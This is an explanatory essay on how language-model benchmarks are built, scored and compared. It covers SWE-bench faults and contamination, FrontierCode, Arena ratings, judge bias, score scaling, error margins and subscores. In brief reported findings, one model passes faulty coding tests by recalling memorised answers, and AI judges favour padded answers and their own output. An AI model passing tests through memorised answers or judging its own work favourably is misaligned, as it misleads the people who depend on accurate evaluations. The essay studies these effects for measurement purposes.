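OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that the tests rejected correct solutions. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the problem description. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the problem but gave its function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem description covered a single bug in a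 mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, where one would expect more faults. Even if all the other problems are fine, that makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "flawed". If those 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only about three percentage points for improvement.

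The second reason was contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench's problems and fixes are all public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each item. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash output the details of a fix when given only the item's ID number.

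The two problems make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. On a faulty item, then, a model that has seen the answer passes and a model that merely writes good code fails. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this is worth, so a reader can't correct old scores by subtracting something. (SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, also showed some contamination, but no model could recite a complete fix.)

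Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for how inconsistent such decisions are. The solutions came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, didn't get to revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't prove that they couldn't have done better.

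FrontierCode, released by Cognition in June 2026, tries to measure what METR's maintainers were judging, which is whether a project's maintainer would merge a change (accept it into the project). In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that working code is now the minimum and that quality separates models. They report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro.

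FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are deliberately incomplete. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a good programmer would look for it and fix both. A Terminal-Bench task, by contrast, may state the exact speed a program must reach and list the features it doesn't need.

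Each task has tests and a list of criteria, and an AI judge helps to apply them. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one of them scores zero. A change that passes all the blocking criteria gets a weighted score for how many of the criteria it meets. This spreads models out more than version 1.1 did. The eight models Cognition compares were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are spread across 28 points on the new version.

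Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, according to Franzen, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The score is an average of partial scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since no change can earn more than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have cleared every blocking criterion. The true share is probably higher, but clearing those criteria isn't quite the same as getting a real maintainer's approval.

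The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. During one check, an agent found a security hole in the accepted version. Some of the original human-written changes might therefore not get full marks.

Cognition has a commercial interest in its own benchmark because it sells coding agents. Its own model, SWE-2, came third of the eight models on version 1.1, with 50.0%, and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. A test rigged in Cognition's favor would probably have ranked SWE-2 higher. Kimi K3, the Chinese model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by almost exactly as much between versions, so the fall gives little reason to think that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks.

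The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for the kind of faults OpenAI found. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself, with its own agent software and GPT-6 Luna as the judge, and gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the solution. These choices can affect scores. When Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models it tests in February 2026, their SWE-bench Verified scores rose significantly, though the models hadn't changed.

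Still larger tests give a model an entire project. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks that run for up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Graders score each result from 0 to 100%, so a half-finished project can earn partial credit. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. FrontierCode gives no credit for a change that is nearly good enough, so Fable's higher score on FrontierSWE than on FrontierCode doesn't mean that it is better at 20-hour projects than at small changes.

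### Writing

A request for a travel post about Hawaii has no answer key, so evaluators ask people to compare two answers, as Arena does in its anonymous battles.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating, *R*, and the difference between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

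$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose model A has a rating of 1500 and model B has 1400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is 1 divided by 1.56, or 64%. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 400 points it is 91%. The two Google models that led Arena's overall board in November had 1527 and 1520 points, so the first should win 51% of their battles.

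Logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, turns the votes into ratings. A computer adjusts the ratings until the formula fits the recorded wins and losses as closely as possible. The 400 in the formula only rescales the ratings to look like chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by LMArena (now Arena), calls this "purely cosmetic".

The rating formula gives each model one fixed strength, so it cannot represent a case where voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle is quite possible with writing, because one model may be funny, another elegant and a third thorough.

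The votes measure preference, and people like long answers with neat formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS published in August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the effect of style from that of content. Their method, style control, adds terms to the regression for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

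Here *β* is a model's rating before rescaling, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *γ* measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The regression estimates the ratings and the *γ* values together.

For length, *z* starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33).

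Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, and the *γ* for length is 0.5 (an invented value). The difference in length divided by the total is 400/800, or 0.5, and multiplying it by *γ* gives 0.25. *σ*(0.25) is 56%, so A should win 56% of the time because it writes more. Without style control, A's rating would be about 43 points too high, while style control would give the two models equal ratings.

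Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a similar voting site from 2025, also corrects for loading time.

Style control can also remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer may win because it is better, for instance because it shows the steps of an argument. The regression can't separate this effect from a preference for length itself, and only an experiment that varied the length of otherwise similar answers could. The problem is worse for writing than for mathematics because length and layout are part of what makes a piece of writing good or bad, so style can't be cleanly separated from quality.

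*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers tested models privately on Arena without disclosing it and published only selected scores. It also found that makers of closed models got much more of Arena's data, which helped them tailor models to its voters. Selective reporting raises a developer's published score even if its models haven't improved. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 5 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 8 points too high on average.

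Human votes are slow to collect, so many evaluators use AI judges instead. Zheng and colleagues measured the biases of such judges in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model picked the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A common remedy is to run the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

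Models used as judges may also favor their own work. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher, and the Claude model about 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure. Those judges are long out of date, but the concern still applies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

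AA-Briefcase, the only test in Artificial Analysis' index with a "writing" tag, is a good example of how evaluators now try to limit these biases. Models produce memos and other files for its 91 tasks. AI judges first check each file against a rubric, a list of requirements that it either meets or doesn't. They then compare pairs of files from different models and decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines the rubric results and both comparisons into one rating.

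Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take turns as the judge, one per comparison. Suppose each judge favors its own company's models by 10 percentage points and is otherwise fair. A Claude model would then have a Claude judge in a third of its comparisons and gain about 3 points overall, instead of the 10 it would gain if Claude judged them all. All three companies' models would benefit equally, but models from Meta or a Chinese company would be at a small disadvantage because they would never have a judge from their own family. For the rubric, the same judge checks a given requirement for every model.

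The two ways of grading can rank models differently. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, but Opus had the higher rating, 1800 to 1785. Opus presumably made up the difference in analysis or presentation. Under the formula above, a 15-point gap would give Opus a win rate of about 52%, so a buyer who cares about how well a model follows instructions could reasonably choose Fable.

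Rubric grading can also miss errors, because the AA-Briefcase judges see the memo but not the files it cites. Artificial Analysis tells them to accept a citation that is specific and well formed, so a memo can pass with a citation that doesn't support its claim. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that also has the "writing" tag, three judges grade each document criterion by criterion, and Artificial Analysis checks for this problem by comparing the document with its sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication gets no credit.

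One can list the requirements for a memo or a legal brief in advance, but these are only part of writing. Creative writing is still scored mostly by votes because nobody has a convincing list of requirements for a good short story.

### What one point stands for

A point represents very different amounts of evidence across the four axes. The figures for the first three tests assume the number of attempts that Artificial Analysis makes.

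| Axis | Test | What one more point means | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | GDP.pdf | 5 more attempts out of 500 that meet every criterion | An AI judge with a list of criteria |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 10 more correct answers out of 1,000 | An answer key |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Extra credit worth about 4 perfect changes out of 396 | Tests, and an AI judge with maintainers' criteria |
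| Writing | Arena's creative writing board | About 1 more win in 700 battles against an equal opponent | People's votes |

Fable 5.2's 6.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in coding is equivalent to about 25 perfect changes out of 396. On a writing leaderboard, a 6.3-point lead would mean about one extra win in 110 battles.

A coding score also compares a model with a fixed standard. Fable's 49.1% doesn't depend on how other models scored, and a maintainer could look at the failed changes to see what was wrong with them. A writing rating only compares models with each other. One model would rank first even if every model on the leaderboard wrote dull stories, and its rating wouldn't show that they were dull.

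## Turning raw scores into a profile with common scales, weights and error margins

A coding score that compares a model with a fixed standard can't be directly compared with a writing rating that ranks it against other models. Even two percentages may not be comparable. Suppose a model scores 70% in both understanding and coding. If most models score 90% in understanding and 40% in coding, then 70% is a poor score in understanding but an excellent one in coding.

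Tests also differ in how much a model can score by guessing, and in what score is good enough. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports how four openly available models did on CALAMITA, an Italian benchmark of 22 challenges built by more than 80 contributors. One challenge consists of true-or-false questions from the Italian driving theory exam. Minerva-7B, which was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, got 52% right, about what random guessing would score. Llama 3.1 70B got 84% right, but the real exam has 30 questions and allows only three mistakes, and the model passed 272 of 1,000 simulated exams.

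Evaluators can correct for guessing by measuring how far a score exceeds a baseline. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) takes as its baseline the score a model would get by always choosing the most common answer:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{baseline}}$$

Dividing the gain over a baseline by the baseline itself favors categories with low baselines. A score of 70% gives 0.4 with a baseline of 50% and 1.8 with a baseline of 25%, while a perfect score gives 1 and 3. Dividing the gain by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline instead gives 0.4 and 0.6, with a maximum of 1 in both cases.

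### Four ways to put scores on one scale

CALAMITA's 95 subtasks use many different measures, including accuracy, correlation with human ratings and word overlap with a reference text. There are four common ways to combine such scores into a category score:

- The plain mean averages the scores as they are.
- Min-max scaling gives the best model on each subtask a 1 and the worst a 0, places the others in proportion between them, and then averages the results.
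- A standard score is a model's distance from the average model, divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average).
- Ranking keeps only the order of the models.

Nissim and colleagues report the first two for each of eight categories. The summarization category has only four subtasks, which makes it easy to try all four methods on the published scores:

| | Minerva-7B | ANITA-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
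|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSA headlines | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Galileo headlines | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Fanpage summaries | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Il Post summaries | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Plain mean | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Min-max mean | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean standard score | −0.89 | −0.46 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

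The larger Llama model is the best summarizer by the plain mean, and the smaller one is the best by the other three methods. The plain mean depends mostly on the ANSA headlines, where the larger model leads by 0.26. On the Il Post summaries the larger model comes last, but only 0.05 behind the winner. Min-max scaling treats both differences as important, and gives the larger model a 0 for Il Post. (The min-max result is so close that rounding in the published scores could reverse it.)

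One subtask can therefore dominate a category, just as one category can dominate an overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) introduces HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread across groups of benchmark items with similar content. When HARMONY is low, the average may mostly reflect one part of the benchmark.

Min-max scores also depend on which models take part. CALAMITA's code category has a single subtask, writing database queries, on which Minerva scored 0.04, Llama 8B 0.36, ANITA 0.38 and Llama 70B 0.46. ANITA's min-max score is 0.81. Without Minerva it would be 0.20, even though ANITA's answers would be the same. The scaling also hides how good the models are. Llama 70B gets the maximum score of 1 for code with fewer than half of its queries right. On a test of harmful stereotypes, all four models scored 100%, but each gets 0.5, the value for a tie.

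Standard scores also depend on which models are in the group. Nissim and colleagues avoided them because the standard deviation of only four models' scores is unstable. Ranks are less sensitive to extreme scores, but a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.26. A buyer who needs to know whether a model can do the job should look at the raw scores, since the other three methods are only useful for comparing models within a fixed group.

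No scaling method can separate categories that share the same items. In CALAMITA, 21 of the 22 subtasks in the reasoning category also belong to the commonsense category, so the two scores will tend to move together.

### Separating the profile from the overall level

A model can have a high score in a category because it is a good model, because the category is easy, or because it is unusually good at that kind of task. Only the last of these is about the shape of its profile. Statisticians separate them by splitting each score into four parts:

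$$\text{score} = \text{grand mean} + \text{model level} + \text{category difficulty} + \text{interaction}$$

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. The model level is a model's average minus the grand mean, and category difficulty is a category's average minus the grand mean, so it is positive for an easy category. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the other three terms.

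Models A and B, the invented pair from the start, both average 75, so the grand mean is 75 and both model levels are zero. The rest works out as follows:

| | Understanding | Reasoning | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Model B's score | 75 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Category average | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Category difficulty | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
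| Model A's interaction | +2.5 | −2.5 | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| Model B's interaction | −2.5 | +2.5 | +12.5 | −12.5 |

A's 90 in coding is 75 + 0 + 2.5 + 12.5, where the last term is the interaction. A model's interactions across the categories form its profile. They define relative strength better than comparing a score with the model's own average does. B's 75 in reasoning equals its average, but reasoning is one of the harder categories here, so B has a slight relative strength in it.

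The method also helps with real data. GPT-4's MT-Bench win rate in reasoning is 15 points below its own average, but the other three models also did badly in reasoning, so GPT-4's interaction there is only about −2.5. Its lowest interaction is in coding, at −5.6. Vicuna-13B's weakness in math is still large after the same adjustment, at −15.4.

With only two models, A's interaction in each area is the negative of B's, so the interactions can't show whether A is bad at writing or B is unusually good at it. Adding models helps, but it also changes the interactions. If we add a model C that scores 85 in understanding, 80 in reasoning, 85 in writing and 70 in coding, A's interaction in coding rises from 12.5 to 16.7 and B's rises from −12.5 to −8.3. A relative strength therefore depends on which models are in the group, and anyone who publishes one should name the group.

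Percentages can also be misleading near the top of the scale. Suppose two models both score 96 in understanding, but the first scores 80 in each of the other three categories and the second scores 60. The first model's interaction in understanding is −7.5 and the second's is +7.5. Understanding therefore seems to be a relative weakness of the better model and a relative strength of the worse one, but the test may be too saturated to tell them apart.

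### Weights

An aggregate score multiplies each category score by a weight and adds up the results. For the programmer who counts coding as half of the total, each of the other three categories gets a sixth:

$$A = \frac{90}{2} + \frac{80 + 70 + 60}{6} = 80 \qquad B = \frac{65}{2} + \frac{75 + 75 + 85}{6} \approx 71.7$$

It is often easier to weight the gaps between the models. A leads B by 5 points in understanding and 25 in coding, and trails by 5 in reasoning and 25 in writing. With equal weights, these gaps cancel out. If the other three categories split the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever coding counts for more than a quarter of the total, and B wins whenever it counts for less. A reader who is unsure about the weights can check how much they would have to change to produce a different result. Here, even a slight change in coding's weight breaks the tie.

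A test's official weight can also differ from its real influence, because a test on which all models score about the same hardly affects the ranking. In Cognition's figures for the two versions of Terminal-Bench, the six models' scores on the older version are so close together that an equal average of both versions puts the models in the same order as the newer version alone.

Individual items can have very unequal weights too. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index gives 10% of the total to 40 physics problems from CritPt and 15% to 3,000 factual questions from AA-Omniscience, so one physics problem counts as much as 50 factual questions. That may be reasonable, since a research problem takes much more work than a factual question, but it makes the total more sensitive to luck on a few items.

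### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have asked, and a model would score slightly differently on another set of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* items right, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 150 items has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The gap between two such scores includes the errors of both, but independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is 3.7 × √2, or 5.3 points, rather than the sum of 7.4.

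Claims about profiles usually involve comparing two gaps. For example, the claim that A's lead over B is larger in coding than in understanding depends on four scores, so its standard error is about twice the 3.7 points for a single score, or 7.5 points. Researchers commonly require a difference of about two standard errors, which random variation alone would produce only 5% of the time. That threshold is about 7 points for one score, 10 for a gap and 15 for a difference between gaps. Reducing the 15 points to 5 would require about 1,300 items per category.

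If models A and B were each tested on 150 items per category, the interactions in their table would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 12.5-point differences in writing and coding would be convincing, but the 2.5-point differences in understanding and reasoning could easily be due to chance.

Many current tests have fewer than 150 items. The science category in Artificial Analysis' index, for example, has 70 command-line tasks and the 40 physics problems. For a model that scored 50% on both with one attempt per item, the standard errors would be 6.0 and 7.9 points, and 4.8 points for the science score as a whole. Artificial Analysis repeats the first test three times and the second five times, which lowers these figures somewhat by averaging out chance variation between a model's attempts, but the error from which tasks the test happens to contain remains.

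Readers should also check what the error bars on a chart represent. CALAMITA's bars show how much scores vary between the subtasks in a category, not how uncertain the category score is. The code category has only one subtask, so its variation is zero and it has no error bar, which makes its score look the most certain even though it has the least evidence behind it.

### Testing models on the same items

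Comparing two models is more precise when they take the same test, as they usually do. Suppose A and B both solve 85 of 150 items, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 5, and neither solves the other 40. A scores 70% and B scores 60%. If we ignore the shared items and treat the two scores as independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 5.5 points. The gap is then less than two standard errors and may be due to chance.

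But the 125 items on which the models had the same result can't explain the difference between them. Only the other 25 matter, and A won 20 of those. If *a* is the number that only A solved and *b* the number that only B solved, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 3.2 points, and the gap is now more than three standard errors. The calculation requires the result for every item, so a reader can't do it from published percentages alone. This is a good reason for evaluators to release item-level results.

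### The problem of many comparisons

When a profile table allows many comparisons, some gaps will look significant by chance. Ten models and four categories give 45 pairs of models and 180 gaps. If all ten models were equally good, about nine of those gaps would still pass the usual 5% significance test. The Bonferroni correction reduces such false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 150 items per category, this would raise the gap needed for significance from about 10 points to about 19.

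Looking for a model's best and worst categories also involves many comparisons. A model with a true score of 70% in all four categories would, on average, have a gap of almost 8 points between its highest and lowest measured scores. A report that called the highest score a strength and the lowest a weakness would always list one of each, even for a model like this.

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, apply a much stricter standard to rankings. They used a statistical method to summarize the results of 5,055 models on 858 questions from six older benchmarks, including MMLU and the math test GSM8K, as three underlying abilities named quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. They then calculated a range of possible ranks for every model on each ability, wide enough that all the ranges for that ability should contain the true ranks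 at once with 95% probability.

In a made-up example, five models score 80, 77, 74, 66 and 60, and only gaps of more than 7 points are reliable. The model with 74 could rank anywhere from first to third, because no model is reliably better and two are reliably worse. The same is true of the models with 80 and 77. The models with 66 and 60 could each rank fourth or fifth.

Huang and Gu show the five top-scoring models for each of the three abilities. Each model's range of ranks includes first place, and many of the ranges cover dozens or hundreds of positions, so the data can't show which model is best at any of them.

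This doesn't mean that the models are equally good. With 5,055 models there are almost 13 million pairs, so the method has to set wide ranges. A buyer comparing five models would get narrower ranges from the same answers. In the paper's simulations, the ranges were correct in every run rather than in the intended 95% of runs, which suggests that they are wider than necessary.

### When a category score is worth reporting

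School testing had this problem long before language models did. Exam boards wanted to report scores for parts of a test, called subscores, so that students would know what to work on. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates a student's true ability in that area better than the total score does.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the calculation. Let *s* be the subscore and *x* the total score, and let *s*ₜ and *x*ₜ be their true values, without measurement error. The test compares how much each score reduces the error of an estimate of *s*ₜ, relative to simply guessing the average for everyone. For the subscore, this reduction equals its reliability, which is how strongly scores on two equivalent versions of the test would correlate. For the total score, it is the product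 of two squared correlations:

$$\text{report the subscore only if} \quad \text{reliability}(s) > \rho^2(s_t, x_t) \times \rho^2(x_t, x)$$

The first correlation measures how closely the true subscore follows the true total. The second, once squared, is the reliability of the total score.

Sinharay and colleagues work through a fifth-grade reading test that fails. It has 55 vocabulary items and 18 comprehension items, and the comprehension subscore has a reliability of 0.59. For the total score, the calculation goes like this:

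1. The comprehension subscore has a standard deviation of 2.05, so its variance is 4.20. Multiplying by the reliability gives a true variance of 2.48.
2. The two subscores have a covariance of 8.86. Adding 2.48 gives 11.34, the covariance of true comprehension with the true total.
3. The true total has a variance of 57.55, so the first squared correlation is 11.34² ÷ (2.48 × 57.55), or 0.90.
4. The total score's reliability is 0.87, and 0.90 × 0.87 is 0.78.

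A student's total score is a better guide to comprehension (0.78) than the comprehension score itself (0.59). The total is also a slightly better guide to vocabulary (0.87) than the vocabulary score (0.85), even though the vocabulary score is based on 55 items. The vocabulary score is reliable, but it is almost the same thing as the total.

Such failures are common. Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no subscore worth reporting. As a rule of thumb, a subscore needs about 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error. In one exam for future teachers, with 30 items in each of four subjects, only the mathematics subscore was worth reporting.

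Results from the same exam show how weak subscores can mislead people. The researchers split its mathematics and science questions into three similar short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On the first test, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, apparently a clear strength and a clear weakness. On the second, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people had the opposite pattern on the first test, with 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, and only 49% of them did better in science on the second. The mathematics questions were easier on average, which probably explains why the first pattern seemed more stable.

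Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulations:

$$\text{value} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

Here *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, again corrected for measurement error. A subscore is worth reporting if the value is above 1. In a medical training exam, one subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41, which gives 1.3. Another had 0.73 and 0.97, which gives 0.9.

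Sinharay and colleagues recommend combining a failed subscore with the total score. In their example, an imaginary candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, although her total is close to average. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from the best combination of the two. On the teachers' exam, such combinations were more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects. Combining scores this way would generally make a language model's profile flatter, but the remaining differences would be more trustworthy.

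### Does the test apply to language models?

Benchmark authors often report subscores, or scores for parts of a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found them in 363 of the 454 cases with an answer. However, researchers seem to have rarely or never applied Haberman's formula to language models. In the closest work, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), Sharma, Nadela and Matteson asked whether the eight subject scores of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, measure different abilities.

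Sharma and colleagues analyzed the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions. If mathematics and chemistry were separate abilities, questions from the same subject should have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the models. But subject explained only 3.5% of the main variation in these patterns. In data simulated with one ability, subject explained 3.1% on average by chance, and anything below 4.2% was unremarkable. The researchers conclude that the subject scores don't justify claims about separate capabilities.

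Their simulations suggest that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, but not small differences between subjects. The models' rankings also varied between subjects a little more than would be expected if a single ability determined them. All the questions were multiple-choice exam questions, so the result provides little evidence about whether coding differs from creative writing.

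The study also found that the questions measured average models precisely but the strongest models poorly. This matters for Haberman's test because reliability depends on how much the models differ. For example, a profile might have four categories of 150 items each, with true scores in any two categories correlating at 0.8. If the models' true scores in each category have a standard deviation of 10 points, a category score has a reliability of 0.88, which is higher than the total's 0.82 on Haberman's test, so the category score is worth reporting. Among close rivals with a standard deviation of 4 points, the figures are 0.53 and 0.68, so the category score is not worth reporting. A profile that helps in choosing among a wide range of models can therefore be useless for choosing among the best few.

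Small samples are also a problem. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method treats the estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, suggests significance tests to deal with this. A benchmark may have only a few dozen models, compared with thousands of test-takers for a school exam, so a narrow pass or fail would be very weak evidence.

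### How radar charts mislead

Profiles often appear as radar charts, like the one LMSYS published for MT-Bench. Readers tend to judge the area that a model's scores outline, which grows with the square of the scores. A model that scores 80 on every axis outlines four times the area of one that scores 40, although its scores are only twice as high.

Starting the axes above zero makes this worse. With 60 at the center, a model that scores 80 on every axis gets a shape with four times the area of one that scores 70.

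The order of the axes is usually arbitrary, but it also affects the area of the shape. If a model has two scores of 90 and two of 30, the area is a third larger when the high scores are next to each other than when they are on opposite sides. A designer could therefore make a model look better by rearranging the axes.

The choice of models can also hide the differences a profile is meant to show. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), which introduces a test of mathematical reasoning, uses radar charts to compare the best, median and worst models in five subjects, along with the average. Models that far apart rarely change rank, as the MT-Bench win rates showed. A chart of the three best models would be a better test of whether rankings depend on the subject, although the lines might be hard to tell apart.

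Error margins are awkward to draw on a radar chart, and most radar charts leave them out. A row of dots for each category, with a line through each dot to show its margin, takes more space but avoids the problems with area and axis order. It also lets a reader see at once which gaps between scores are too small to trust.

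## What rankings by category show that an overall ranking hides

Ranking models by category is useful only if their order changes between categories by more than chance would produce. There is good evidence that it does, though mostly among models of similar overall strength.

### How often two models swap places

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* provides the most systematic measurement of how much a model's rank changes between categories. It tested 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download), with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on 32,954 English items and ranked them separately in each category. The median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart across subjects and three places apart across skills.

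In 31 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models (29.5%), one model did better in science and the other in art and sports. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 0.705 − 0.295, or 0.41. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. A model's rank in science is therefore a poor guide to its rank in art and sports. However, this is one of 15 possible pairings of the six broad subjects, and it may be one of the most extreme.

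The researchers also compared pairs of models with overall accuracies no more than 5 points apart. For each pair, they calculated a profile gap, the average absolute difference between the two models' scores across categories. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the median profile gap was 4.70 points for subjects and 5.02 for skills. The largest profile gap was 8.46 points.

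This comparison is a little uneven because leads in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score but not in a profile gap. For example, the invented models A and B have equal averages but a profile gap of 15. Random error also adds to a profile gap, so even two identical models would have a gap above zero.

A rough calculation suggests that random error explains only a small part of the result. The six broad subjects have about 5,500 items each on average. If two equally good models both get 60% right, the gap between them in one subject has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which would produce a profile gap of about 0.7. If the researchers used the 64 narrow subjects instead, with about 515 items each, chance would produce a profile gap of about 2.4. Even then, removing the random error would only reduce the observed 4.70 points to about 4.0. (The variances subtract, not the gaps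 themselves.)

The swaps between science and art can be checked in a similar way. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a random pair of models swaps places depends on *r*, the correlation between their scores in the two subjects:

$$P(\text{swap}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

Random error would swap some pairs even if every model were exactly as good at art as at science. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 points, random error would lower *r* to 0.993 and swap about 4% of pairs with 5,500 items per subject, or about 9% with 1,000. The observed 29.5% corresponds to an *r* of 0.60, so most of the swaps are probably real.

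Differences between a model's subject rankings may not all reflect subject knowledge. Subjects can also differ in their mix of multiple-choice and free-form questions, and a model that handles one format badly will rank lower in subjects where that format is common.

### Changing the mix of questions

If models have different strengths, the overall ranking should depend on how many items of each kind are in the test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* checked this by building 1,000-item tests in four ways: picking items at random, balancing them by subject, copying the subject mix of MixEval, and copying that of Chatbot Arena. It repeated the process 100 times.

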